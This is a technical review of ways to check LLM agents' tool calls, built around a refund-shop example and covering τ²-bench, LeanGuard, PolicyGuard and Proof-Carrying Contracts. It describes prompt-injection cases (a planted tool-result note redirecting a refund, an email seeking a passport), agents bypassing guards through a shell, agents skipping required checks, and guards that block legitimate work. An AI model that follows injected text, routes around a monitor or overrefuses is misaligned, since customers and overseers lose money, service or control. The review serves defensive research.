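| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.5% | 116 | 12.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 60.1% | 93 | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.9% | 144 | 8.4% |

The paper's introduction describes these as rates among successful runs, but the last column must include failed runs too, because Qwen2.5-72B's rate is calculated from 144 runs and only about 78 of its 200 runs reached the correct final state. Among its successful runs with a state-changing call, the rate must have been at least 15%.

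Agents most often skipped a check when changing the flights on a reservation, and the tool they most often failed to use was `get_flight_status`. The researchers had added this lookup tool and one other to the benchmark, so the rates might differ with the original tools. Some agents also charged or refunded the payment method on the old reservation without checking that it was still in the customer's account.

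The rates depend heavily on the code that searches the trajectory. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7% of them. Code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched every label, so the researchers used it for the main results. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near miss, but more than half of the cases it flagged were false alarms, and it gave rates of 17% and 20% for the same runs. The labelled runs contained only about 28 near misses, so there is still some doubt about how well the chosen code would work elsewhere.

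The researchers also note that a mistake in a ToolGuard guard would make their measurement wrong too, and that they used only one benchmark. *PolicyGuide* counted calls instead of runs and obtained higher figures. In successful runs, an unguarded agent made 25.4% of its state-changing airline calls and 47.6% of its state-changing retail calls without a required lookup.

*Soteria* describes a run in which GPT-5.4-mini cancelled two airline reservations without checking whether the customer had already flown. It had also upgraded one of them to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, which *Soteria* counts as a second violation. τ²-bench gave the run full credit. The missing check is harder to defend than the upgrade, which the benchmark's creators may have considered acceptable, since the final database matched the goal state.

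A developer can catch near misses with an order assertion, such as the one for clause (c), or by making the simulated customer lie. If the customer says the lamp cost $120, an agent that doesn't check will refund too much, and the final state will be wrong. The developer would need a false version of each claim the agent is supposed to verify. *Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, describes AgentPex, a tool that automates the first approach by extracting rules from the agent's instructions and checking finished trajectories against them.

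### Contracts with more than one acceptable outcome

If the order system is down when a customer asks about a lamp, the agent can apologise and suggest trying later, or it can pass the case to a member of staff. Both responses are acceptable, but a test with one expected answer would fail one of them. Song's behaviour contract, which adapts Meyer's design by contract, instead defines a class of acceptable outcomes, and the agent passes if it produces any of them.

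The contract has five parts:

- **Context** covers the caller's authority and the evidence the agent needs.
- **Input** is the request or event that starts the run.
- **Acceptable outcomes** can include a solution, a justified refusal to decide, or a transfer to a person.
- **Verdict** is the procedure that grades a trajectory, using code where possible and a language model for qualities such as the clarity of an explanation.
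- **Operating limits** cover cost, time and the number of tool calls.

Song illustrates this with an ordinary program that divides 1,300 kilowatts of demand between two data centres, with capacities of 1,000 and 500. The first site can take anything from 800 to 1,000, so there are 201 valid answers in whole kilowatts. The test checks that the shares add up to 1,300 and that neither exceeds its site's capacity.

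A contract should also distinguish missing evidence from a negative result. In the same example, demand is 600 kilowatts and the second site has 400 available, so a verified capacity of zero at the first site means a shortage of 200 kilowatts. If the first site's record is missing, nobody knows whether there is a shortage. One version of the program used a common shortcut, replacing missing values with zero, and reported the shortage in both cases. Under the contract, the program must instead report insufficient evidence and name the site whose record is missing. The refund agent could make the same mistake by telling a customer that order A-1042 doesn't exist when the lookup timed out.

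Song sorts every run into one of five classes. For the refund agent, they could look like this, with the most serious first:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Prohibited action | The agent refunds $120 on the $80 lamp |
| Incorrect conclusion | The lookup times out and the agent says the order doesn't exist |
| Avoidable abstention | The agent passes a straightforward $80 refund to staff |
| Appropriate abstention | The order system is down, so the agent says so and passes the case to staff |
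| Correct resolution | The agent refunds $80 to card-4417 |

Counting avoidable abstentions prevents an agent from passing its safety tests by handing every customer to a person. Counting prohibited actions separately prevents a better average from hiding them. In an example with invented numbers, Song imagines a new prompt for an agent that approves product reviews. The number of test cases it passes rises from 182 to 191 out of 200, but it now publishes three reviews containing personal data, which the old version never did. (The paper gives the new pass rate as 93.5%, but its own counts add up to 95.5%.)

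Song would block that release, because every safety-rule case has to pass all of its three to five trials. Even this strict standard doesn't establish that violations never happen. If twenty cases are run five times each and all 100 runs pass, the upper bound on the violation rate is still about 3%, and that holds only if the runs can count as a random sample.

For ordinary quality, Song compares the old and new versions on the same cases with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where their results differ. If the new version fixes b cases and breaks c, the statistic is:

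(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

With 12 cases fixed and 3 broken, the test statistic is 64/15, or 4.27. This exceeds 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the improvement is probably real. However, the test gives every case equal weight, so the result would be the same even if the agent had issued refunds to strangers in the three broken cases.

Song presents a method but does not measure how well it works on a live agent. The power-allocation example does not use a language model, and a controlled study is left for future work.

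### Testing the policy

An agent can pass every test of a rule that is itself wrong, so the rules need their own tests. These are cheap, because a developer can give proposed calls directly to the rule without running a model. For clause (a), a useful set would be:

| Refund on the $80 lamp | Expected verdict |
|---|---|
| $80.00 | Allow |
| $80.01 | Refuse |
| $0.01 | Allow |
| $0.00 | Refuse |
| −$5.00 | Refuse |
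| $80.00, with no price on the order record | Refuse |

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* tested 16 airline rules that a model had compiled from τ²-bench's policy document. The rules gave the right verdict on 32 of 33 hand-written cases, missing only a flight change paid for with a travel certificate, which the policy forbids. When the researchers replayed the benchmark's recorded conversations, as *NOMOS* does before releasing its rules, the compiled rules behaved exactly like a set that a person had audited, presumably because no recorded conversation exposed the missing rule.

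Recorded conversations can still help estimate how a new rule would affect everyday work. Clearstone's *Testing*, the documentation for a small Python project, shows how to run a proposed policy over 1,000 recorded conversations and list the ones it would block. The result is most reliable up to the first blocked call in each conversation. After that, the agent would have received an error message and might have continued differently, so the rest of the recording no longer applies.

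When the policy changes, a developer can run the old and new rules on the same cases and list every verdict that differs. Suppose the shop raises its daily limit from $500 to $600. A $200 refund after $400 of refunds that day should change from refused to allowed, and a refund to a stranger's card should still be refused. Comparing totals can miss changes in individual verdicts. Clearstone's regression example checks whether the number of flagged trajectories is the same before and after a change to the agent, so it would pass if the change fixed ten violations and introduced ten others.

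Song recommends adding a permanent test case for every failure found in production. Reviewers can retire a case if a policy change means it no longer applies, but they shouldn't remove one just because the agent fails it. Song also uses a program to check that every rule in the contract has at least one scenario and one automated test.

### When a wider permission breaks a workflow

Testing single calls can miss a problem with permissions that have a limited number of uses. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) studies policies that grant such permissions. When the agent makes a call, the guard searches the permissions in order and deducts one use from the first that matches and has a use left.

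Suppose the refund agent may refund the chair once (permission 1) and the lamp once (permission 2). A developer then widens permission 1 to cover either item, but it can still be used only once.

| Refunds, in order | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chair, lamp | Both run | Both run |
| Lamp, chair | Both run | The chair refund is refused |
| Lamp, lamp | The second is refused | Both run |

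Under the widened policy, a lamp refund uses permission 1, which leaves no permission for the chair refund. The policy therefore blocks a legitimate refund and also allows the lamp to be refunded twice. A test of each refund on its own would pass, and so would a test that refunds the chair first.

A better rule for choosing which permission to use can't always avoid this. Suppose one permission covers the lamp or the chair, another covers the lamp or the desk, and each can be used once. If the customer asks for the lamp first, the guard has to use up one of the permissions before it's clear whether the customer will ask for the chair or the desk next, so either choice could be wrong.

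Shivakumar and colleagues analysed 67 systematically altered policies to see how policy mistakes show up. They searched each one for a forbidden sequence of calls and for a sequence that completed useful work.

| Effect of the alteration | Policies |
|---|---|
| Permitted too much | 5 |
| Lost useful work | 22 |
| Both | 2 |
| No change found | 31 |
| Rejected at parsing | 7 |

Of the 29 alterations with a detected effect, a test suite that checked only for violations would have caught 7 and missed the 22 that only blocked useful work. Some of the 31 alterations with no detected effect may also be harmful. The analysis checked whether at least one useful sequence still existed, so a policy could block one workflow and still pass if another remained.

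Agenra therefore also checks whether a revised policy preserves every sequence that the old one allowed. It compares the two policies' records of used permissions. If every call that the old policy can count against a permission can also be counted against one under the new policy, and this remains true after each call is counted, the new policy allows every old sequence. Adding a permission at the end of the list, increasing the number of times a permission can be used, or swapping two permissions that can never match the same call always meets this condition. For other changes, the program proposes a way of matching the two records and Lean checks it.

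In a test on 51 revisions that the researchers wrote, Agenra certified all 21 that preserved every old sequence and none of the 30 that didn't. Most checks took around a tenth of a second. Searching for forbidden sequences was much slower. In an application that sends a report to one recipient, searching sequences of up to six events took 0.8 seconds, while searching sequences of up to eight took 154 seconds.

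A revision can preserve every old workflow and still be unsafe. For example, raising the report application's limit from one email to two keeps every old sequence but allows a second email, which the task was supposed to rule out. A developer needs to check both that the old workflows still run and that the revision doesn't allow behaviour the task should rule out.

The researchers also applied the check to a real change in Dyad, an open-source tool for building applications, which had raised its free allowance from five messages to ten. Agenra certified the change. But when the researchers ran Dyad's quota code, they found that it returns a message to the allowance if sending fails and resets the allowance after a time. Their model does neither, so the certificate covers only successful messages within one period.

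## Checking each call before it runs

Tests before release can't show what the agent will do with the next customer, so the shop also puts a guard between the model and its tools. Suppose the agent has looked up the lamp order, the customer has agreed to an $80 refund to card-4417, and the model proposes the call. The guard handles it in six steps:

1. It intercepts the call before it reaches `issue_refund`.
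2. It collects trusted evidence. The price, the card and any earlier refunds come from the order system. The lookup and the confirmation come from the guard's own log.
3. It evaluates the rules against the call and this evidence.
4. It reaches a verdict, which here is to allow the refund.
5. It notes in the log that the refund is under way, then runs the tool.
6. It records whether the refund succeeded, failed or ended without a clear answer.

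In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe a guard that follows this sequence. Its rules are programs in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, so the researchers could prove that the guard applies them correctly. The agent produces ordinary tool calls, not Lean code, and LeanGuard treats each call as untrusted data.

### Other routes to the same effect

The guard on `issue_refund` is useful only if the agent has no other way to send money. If the agent also has a shell, and the password for the payment service is on the same machine, the agent can write a script that pays the customer directly, and the guard never runs.

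In security engineering, a reference monitor is a component that checks every access. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies J. P. Anderson's criteria for reference monitors to agents: the monitor must run on every access, resist tampering, and be small enough to verify. A monitor isn't tamper-resistant if the agent can edit its rules, so Shivakumar and colleagues let the agent request calls but not change the policy or issue approvals. They leave the application to protect the monitor and its path to the tools.

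In many products, the guard is a hook that the agent framework runs before each tool call. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one such design, the Open Agent Passport from the company APort. One of its stated assumptions is that the framework runs the hook every time.

According to *Kairos* (2026), a monitor at this level sees only the actions the agent declares. *AgentBouncer* (2026) works at a lower level by intercepting system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. One tool call may run a script that makes hundreds of system calls, and *AgentBouncer* can block a harmful one while letting the rest go ahead. A fixed profile covers the predictable requests, and a language model decides the others. This would catch the script that contacts the payment service. It wouldn't help much with clause (a), because a request to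 open a network connection doesn't show what the customer paid for the lamp.

### Why the agent's word is not evidence

Clause (e) requires the customer's confirmation. The model may well output "the customer agreed", but this could be a mistake or repeated from something it read. In Sankar and colleagues' example, a tool result contains a planted note saying that the customer has approved an exchange, with the price difference to go on a gift card. The card belongs to the attacker. Without a guard, the agent follows the note. LeanGuard refuses the call because it has no record of a confirmation and the card isn't on the customer's account. The agent then asks the customer, and the corrected call goes through.

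To get a confirmation, LeanGuard prepares a proposal containing the exact action, its arguments, the record it affects and the details the customer will see. It also includes a revision, which is a fingerprint of the relevant backend data at that moment. A confirmation counts only if it matches the whole proposal and has not been used or withdrawn. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a similar method, computing a SHA-256 digest of the complete call, which is a short code that changes if any part of the call changes. A customer's approval of $80 to card-4417 therefore does not cover $80 to card-9920 or a second $80 to card-4417.

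This is stronger than Agent-C's confirmation tool, which the agent itself calls, but something still has to turn the customer's answer into a record. A button on the shop's website does this reliably. In a chat, some program has to decide whether "fine, I suppose" means yes, and LeanGuard's proofs don't cover that step. In the experiments, a separate language model acted as the confirmation screen and sometimes got the record wrong, such as when it left the customer's payment limit out of an approval.

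A rule can also use trusted evidence but check too little of it. Uchibeke's sample refund policy compares the amount with a fixed limit per transaction, and the reason code with an approved list. No rule in the sample checks the order, so a $120 refund on the $80 lamp would pass if it was under the limit. The reason code is a field in the request, so the agent can choose one that the policy accepts unless the shop fills it in from its own records.

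Trusted records can be wrong too. Shivakumar and colleagues note that if someone has tampered with a company's directory, a monitor can follow its lookup rule correctly and still approve a message to the wrong address.

### When the guard can't complete a check

Suppose a rule allows a refund only if the shop hasn't already refunded the order:

```
allow issue_refund
  when  not already_refunded(order)
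```

If the order system times out, the guard's code treats the missing answer as false. The guard's check negates that answer, so it passes and the refund runs without any information about the order. Cedar has a similar weakness when a forbid policy reads a missing attribute.

LeanGuard keeps errors separate from false answers and fails closed, meaning it refuses the call if any relevant part of the policy produces an error. The Open Agent Passport also refuses the call when the authorisation service is unavailable or no policy covers the tool. Operators can switch it to fail open during development, and the audit log records the switch.

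The drawback of failing closed is that the guard's own faults can make it refuse calls. Of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped on τ²-bench, 72 had broken no rule and were stopped because the code that prepares the evidence had mishandled the precision of a price. On another benchmark, DTap, LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine what they would do. Almost half were general shell commands. Another 835 were orders to buy or sell shares at the market price, where the guard couldn't work out the cost in advance.

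### When the record changes after the check

An agent looks up the lamp order at 10:00 and finds no refunds. At 10:04 a member of staff refunds the customer, and at 10:05 the agent, relying on its earlier lookup, proposes refunding another $80. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes the general case, in which an agent reads a record and later makes an update that depends on it, but another process changes the record in between.

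*Mind the Gap* (2025) tries to reduce such errors on the agent's side. GPT-4o labels vulnerable pairs of tools, such as a lookup followed by a refund, and a monitor watches for those pairs during the run. The monitor can halt the call and alert the user, or replace the pair with a single tool that does both jobs without returning to the model in between. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), these measures, together with rewritten prompts, reduced the share of runs with the flaw from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks.

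A guard that reads the order record itself, just before the refund, shortens the gap from minutes to a fraction of a second, but two calls can still arrive within that time. LeanGuard therefore records a reservation before it runs the tool, so a second request for the same single-use refund fails even if the first hasn't finished.

The reservation also covers payments whose outcome is unknown, such as when the payment service times out. LeanGuard keeps the reservation, still counts the refund toward any daily limit, and doesn't retry automatically. The customer may have to wait while someone finds out whether the money was sent, but the shop won't pay twice.

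A reservation can't stop a refund that an employee issues from another screen, because that refund never reaches the guard. To close this last gap, `issue_refund` itself has to check the total and make the payment in one database transaction, which fails if the record has changed.

### LeanGuard's admission formula

LeanGuard has three kinds of rule. A permit states that a class of calls is allowed in principle, a requirement is a condition that must also hold, and a forbid rules a call out. The guard combines them like this:

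allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ f₂ ∨ …) ∧ no evaluation error

The letters p, r and f stand for the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to the call. At least one permit and every requirement must hold, no forbid may hold, and the evaluation must finish without an error. The rules can use "previously", "once" and "since" to refer to earlier events.

For the refund shop, one permit could cover `lookup_order` and `issue_refund`, with a requirement for each of clauses (a) to (e):

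| Proposed call | What the guard finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $80 to card-4417, after a lookup and a confirmation | The permit and all the requirements hold | Allow |
| Refund $120 to card-4417, after a lookup and a confirmation | The amount requirement fails | Refuse |
| Refund $80, with no price on the order record | The amount requirement produces an error | Refuse |
| Issue store credit | No permit covers the tool | Refuse |

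Clauses (a) and (b) can stay separate as requirements, because both must hold. As allow rules, they would have to share one condition.

### What the theorem proves

The program that evaluates these rules could have a bug, such as treating a confirmation from before the last refund as still valid. Sankar and colleagues therefore defined the meaning of the rule language a second time, independently of the program, using a Lean library for temporal logic. They proved that the program and this second definition agree for every possible history, and that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the admission formula under the second definition. Lean checks the proofs once, when the developer builds the policy, so they add no delay to individual calls.

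This protects the shop only if two more conditions hold. The evidence must be faithful, meaning that the guard reads the shop's real order record and the code that reads it works. Interception must also be complete, so that every call with consequences goes through the guard. If the agent can reach the payment service from a shell, it can bypass the guard, and the shop can lose money even though the theorem still holds.

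Like VeriGuard's proofs, the theorem doesn't show that the rules express the written policy. For τ²-bench, a language model drafted the rules and people corrected them, producing 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean. They cover only the parts of the policy that a check on tool calls can enforce.

### Five kinds of forbidden call

Sankar and colleagues sort policy-violating calls into five categories. The last column gives the number that LeanGuard stopped on τ²-bench:

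| Category | Example from the refund shop | Calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid invocation | The amount is the word "eighty" | 551 |
| State incompatibility | The customer hasn't paid for the order yet | 157 |
| Temporal incompatibility | The agent hasn't looked up the order | 411 |
| Authorisation failure | The customer hasn't confirmed, or the order is someone else's | 572 |
| Policy prohibition | The refund would go to a different card, even though the customer agreed | 313 |

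The column adds up to more than 1,702 because one call can belong to several categories. Nearly all the invalid invocations came from telecom agents trying to use tools on the customer's own phone. In 338 of the authorisation failures, the agent tried to change something without the customer's confirmation, and 268 involved a record that didn't belong to the customer. A few rules were stricter than the benchmark's policy, and 164 of the temporal failures broke only those rules.

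### LeanGuard on τ²-bench

The researchers tested five Qwen models on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks, running each task once in each of three settings:

| | No guard | Guard, bare denial | Guard, denial with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs that a model judge flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

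The zeros are guaranteed, as they were for Agent-C, because the same rules determined which calls were blocked and which were counted. The 33 calls came from 28 of 1,390 runs, or 2%. These counts are minimums because the researchers got them by replaying the unguarded runs and couldn't check confirmations that way.

The fall in completed tasks could be due to chance when denials come with explanations, but probably not when they don't. With explanations, completion fell from 73.9% to 66.0% in retail but rose slightly in the other two domains, so the average understates the loss in retail. When the researchers ran one model four times on each task in the benchmark's official test set, its retail success rate fell from 86.9% to 75.0%. Some of this loss may come from one of the stricter rules, which allows only one modification per retail order and stopped 158 calls.

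The judge, the largest of the five models, read each run and compared it with the benchmark's written policy. LeanGuard had allowed every call that the judge flagged in the guarded runs, so either the rules or the judge had missed something. In the setting with explanations, the judge flagged 97 calls in 88 runs. It flagged 38 of them as lacking the customer's agreement, although LeanGuard had a confirmation on record. Those records were sometimes wrong, so not all 38 are the judge's mistakes. Another 22 depended on facts the judge didn't have, such as whether a phone line was abroad. Most of the rest concerned matters that the Lean rules don't cover, including premature transfers to a human.

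All five models are small, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and come from one family. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often the strongest current models would attempt a forbidden call or how well they would handle a refusal.

### LeanGuard on DTap

DTap tests agents against prompt injection, where the malicious instruction is either in the prompt (a direct attack) or in content that the agent reads (an indirect attack). Sankar and colleagues used seven of the benchmark's 14 domains and gave the agent permission to read the customer's own records and public data, but not to change anything. LeanGuard returned explanations throughout.

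| Domain | Harmless tasks completed, without → with LeanGuard | Successful direct attacks, without → with LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 0.0% |
| All seven | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% |

Indirect attacks fell from 22.3% to 3.8% overall, but the travel row shows why these figures make the guard look better than it is. Blocking all bookings prevents fraudulent ones, but it also stops the agent from making the customer's booking. In telecom, the harmless tasks rarely required a change, so the agent could complete as many as before. A real deployment would have to permit some changes, and the experiment didn't measure how many attacks would then succeed. The percentages also leave out about 10% of the unguarded runs and 14% of the guarded ones, which the benchmark failed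 to score.

LeanGuard allowed no state-changing calls in the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false statement of company policy or a request for the customer's passport number under a pretext. A guard on tool calls doesn't check the agent's replies, so in the refund shop the agent could still promise a $120 refund that the guard would block.

### What the agent does after a refusal

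From a bare denial, the agent learns only that the call didn't run. LeanGuard's fuller message names the rule that failed and adds a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". With the fuller message, agents repeated exactly the same call after 22% of refusals, compared with 30% after bare denials. They also more often met the missing requirement and then carried out the action, doing so for 48 of 526 refused actions (9.1%), compared with 34 of 620 (5.5%).

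Even 9.1% is low, but many refusals had no recovery to make. The researchers sorted 1,613 of them by what would have fixed the problem:

| What was needed | Refusals |
|---|---|
| A different tool, from the agent's own set | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different argument values | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
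| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

The best response differs from row to row. It should identify the step if the agent skipped one, or indicate that the agent can stop trying if it has already issued the refund.

The guard should also return an explicit refusal when it blocks a call. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a study of search tools, cites evidence that agents treat an empty result as data, and that the wording of an error message affects whether they recover. If the guard blocked a refund and returned nothing, the agent might tell the customer the money was on its way.

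A program can sometimes correct a refused call by changing its arguments. Sankar and colleagues wrote a search that tries up to 32 edits to a refused call and returns the first one it can prove the policy allows. It found a repair for 88 of the 252 refusals in that row, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Of these repairs, 64 redirected a refund to the original payment method, and 18 switched the payment for a flight change from a travel certificate to a card. The search ran afterwards on recorded refusals, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent had later made the same correction itself, and 16 of those runs succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66.

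A repair that the policy permits may not be what the customer wants. For example, a customer who asks for a refund to a new card may have closed the old one. The developer has to specify which edits preserve the customer's intention, and the shop's agent should ask the customer again before it sends the money somewhere other than the new card.

Some refused calls need human review. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu et al., 2026) tests a guard that can pass a call, block it or return corrective feedback. The agent may retry up to a set limit, after which the guard blocks the call permanently and sends the full history to a person. The guard checks for missing arguments, skipped tools and unnecessary calls, so its checks concern competence more than policy. Across six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, the guard corrected 19.9% of failures and wrongly interfered in 0.5% of cases.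 The Open Agent Passport also has a verdict for cases that need human approval, but Uchibeke notes that the reference software doesn't implement it yet.

The guard can hold the action while a person decides. *Kairos* holds a file change by applying it to a copy that only the agent can see. The agent continues working, and the real file stays as it was until the monitor releases the change. If the monitor refuses the change, it has to tell the agent, which would otherwise carry on as though the change had happened. A refund is harder to hold, because a customer who hears that the money has been sent will expect it to arrive.

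The last option is to stop the run, as AgentSpec can. This makes sense when the agent keeps trying to pay an unknown account, but not when it has only skipped a lookup.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts

LeanGuard itself decides whether a call complies, whereas *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent to prove that it does. The agent submits a mathematical proof with each tool call, and a program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, a 1997 technique in which a program comes with a proof of its own safety. The untrusted agent has to find the proof, which can be difficult, while the Airlock only has to check it, which is comparatively easy.

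The contract doesn't list permitted calls. It states what must always be true, and each tool has a model of the states that a call could lead to. From these, the Airlock writes the statement that the agent has to prove:

for every state s that fits what the agent can see and satisfies the contract, every state s′ that the call could lead to from s also satisfies the contract

The agent must also show that the tool's model covers the call, because otherwise there would be no states s′ and the statement would be vacuously true.

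Suppose the shop's contract states that total refunds on an order never exceed the price paid. The agent can see that the customer paid $80 and has received no refunds yet. For an $80 refund, it proves that 0 + 80 ≤ 80. No such proof exists for a $120 refund, so that call can't run.

Because the state can change between the check and the execution, the agent's proof must also stay valid for a set number of steps after the agent last saw the state, allowing for everything that could happen in that time. If staff may refund up to $20 in total on the same order at any time, the agent can prove that a $60 refund is safe but not an $80 one, because the total could reach $100. An ordinary guard would allow the $80 refund if staff hadn't refunded anything yet.

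The paper's main example is a travel contract between a family and an agency whose agent the family can't inspect. The trip may cost at most 2,000 euros, and every hotel needs a rating of at least 7 from an assessor both sides agreed on. The agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. It can't supply a proof, because the hotel has no rating at first and then receives a 5. Later the agent receives an email with an instruction to send the family's passport to an outside address. That call also fails, because the contract names the consulate as the only recipient. In both cases the Airlock checks only the proof and doesn't detect the commission or the injected instruction.

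Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds at every moment, even for a malicious agent, under four assumptions:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The tool models include everything that can really happen.
- The Airlock's own routine starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps it there between calls.
- The Airlock runs as specified.

The second is similar to LeanGuard's need for faithful evidence, but more demanding. LeanGuard needs the current state of the order, while the Airlock also needs a correct account of what each tool might do. If the payment service can add a fee that its model leaves out, the trip can go over budget despite a valid proof. The contract can also omit something the parties meant to include. In one of the paper's examples, the contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match.

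Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their theory in Lean but haven't tested the system with working agents, so nobody knows how often an agent would find its proofs in time, or how much work that would take. The method seems most promising where the safe actions are hard to list in advance, or where two parties don't trust each other's software. Checking the refund shop's limits takes only a comparison or an addition, which an ordinary guard can do without asking the agent for a proof.

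## Rules that need a model's judgement

Clauses (a) to (d) of the refund policy can be checked by comparison with recorded facts alone. So can clause (e) if the customer confirms by pressing a button, because the system records the press and the guard can read that record. If the customer replies in a chat instead, a program has to interpret the message. Suppose the agent offers to refund $80 to card-4417 and the customer replies, "If it arrives before Friday, then yes." A keyword search would find "yes", but the customer has agreed only on a condition.

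Clause (f) allows a goodwill payment only for serious inconvenience. A birthday present that arrives the day after the party may qualify, but a lampshade that arrives two weeks late while the customer is abroad probably doesn't. No field in the order record distinguishes these cases, and the shop can't list every kind of inconvenience in advance.

A model verifier is a guard in which a language model makes such decisions.

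### How a model verifier works

*PolicyGuard*, a June 2026 paper, describes a verifier that runs once for each state-changing call:

1. The agent proposes a call. Read-only calls skip the verifier.
2. A second model receives the call, the policy document, a checklist for that tool, and the conversation so far, including tool results.
3. The model marks each requirement on the checklist as met or not met.
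4. It passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it also writes one to three sentences telling the agent what is wrong and what to do next.

For the $80 refund, the output might look like this:

| Requirement | Finding |
|---|---|
| The agent looked up the order | Met |
| The amount is at most the price paid | Met |
| The customer confirmed this refund | Not met, because the customer agreed only if the money arrives before Friday |
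| **Verdict** | Block |
| **Message to the agent** | "Tell the customer that refunds take up to five days, and ask whether to go ahead." |

The verifier is instructed to trust values from tool results, not from the customer. A language model writes the checklists in advance, and they are only advisory, so an unmet item doesn't force a refusal if the policy document doesn't require it. This is useful because the checklists contain mistakes. The researchers found that 34 of the airline policy's 43 requirements appeared exactly in the checklists, 8 appeared partially and 1 was missing. The checklists also gave a free baggage allowance of three bags where the policy gives four.

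The paper includes a short proof of why a guard needs the history. Let p be the probability that a call complies, given the call and everything before it. A guard that sees only the call has to give identical calls the same score, and its lowest possible average squared error is:

E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | call)]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, and the second is the extra error from ignoring the history. Suppose half of all $80 refund calls follow a clear confirmation and half follow none. With the history, p is always 1 or 0, so the first term is zero. Without it, the best the guard can do is score every call 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. This limit applies to any guard that receives only the call, whether it runs code or a model. A coded guard that keeps a log of confirmations avoids it.

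### PolicyGuard and ToolGuard on the airline tasks

The researchers tested PolicyGuard on the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, with four trials per task. The agent should refuse a request in 24 of the tasks and carry one out in the other 26. The verifier always used the same model as the agent, so a strong verifier couldn't make up for a weak agent. The researchers also tested ToolGuard, which generates Python checks from the policy. The table shows how many tasks the agent completed in all four trials, with pass^4 in the last column.

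| Agent's model | Guard | Refusal tasks (24) | Action tasks (26) | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 18 | 5 | 46% |
| | ToolGuard | 21 | 5 | 52% |
| | PolicyGuard | 24 | 5 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23 | 13 | 72% |
| | ToolGuard | 24 | 5 | 58% |
| | PolicyGuard | 24 | 15 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 18 | 6 | 48% |
| | ToolGuard | 19 | 3 | 44% |
| | PolicyGuard | 24 | 6 | 60% |

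Across the three models, PolicyGuard raised pass^4 by 12, 6 and 12 percentage points, while ToolGuard changed it by +6, −14 and −4. Nearly all of PolicyGuard's gain came from the refusal tasks. It had little effect on the action tasks, most of which the agents failed with or without it. ToolGuard blocked 71% to 79% of the state-changing calls that agents proposed, compared with 37% to 58% for PolicyGuard, and two of the three models completed fewer action tasks with ToolGuard than without it.

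The comparison is partly unfair to ToolGuard, because the researchers used its public code, whose guards don't receive the conversation. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the value of reading the conversation than for using a model instead of code.

A separate experiment measured the effect of the dialogue. It used GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, with a simpler version of the verifier that had the policy document but no checklist. When the researchers removed the messages between the customer and the agent from the verifier's input, none of the 104 runs on action tasks succeeded, compared with 26% when the messages were included. Without the messages, the verifier had no evidence of any confirmation, so it couldn't recognise a legitimate call.

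Even 26% was well below the 43% the agent achieved with no guard. The full version, with both the checklist and the policy document, reached 44%. The checklist seems to have stopped GPT 5.4 from demanding things the policy doesn't require. When the researchers kept the checklist but removed the policy document and made every item mandatory, success on the action tasks fell to 29%.

Using a separate verifier also worked better than asking the agent to check its own work. When GPT 5.4 reviewed each of its own calls with the same policy and checklist, its pass^4 rose to only 50%.

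### How certain the improvement is

With 50 tasks, a few lucky runs can shift pass^4 by several points. The 95% interval for PolicyGuard's improvement runs from 2 to 24 points for GPT 5.4 and from 0 to 26 for Gemini. For Claude, the researchers ran four more trials of each task and compared average success rates instead of pass^4. The gain was 4 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 7.5.

Pooling the three models, with each task counted once per model, gives stronger evidence. In 20 cases, PolicyGuard succeeded in all four trials and the unguarded agent didn't, while the reverse happened in 5 (p = 0.003). But the three models attempted the same 50 tasks, so the cases aren't fully independent and the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than that p-value suggests. On the action tasks alone, the split was 7 to 5, which could easily be chance.

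The airline gains also didn't carry over to τ²-bench's other domains, retail and telecom. With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuard increased the number of tasks solved by just one out of 114 in each.

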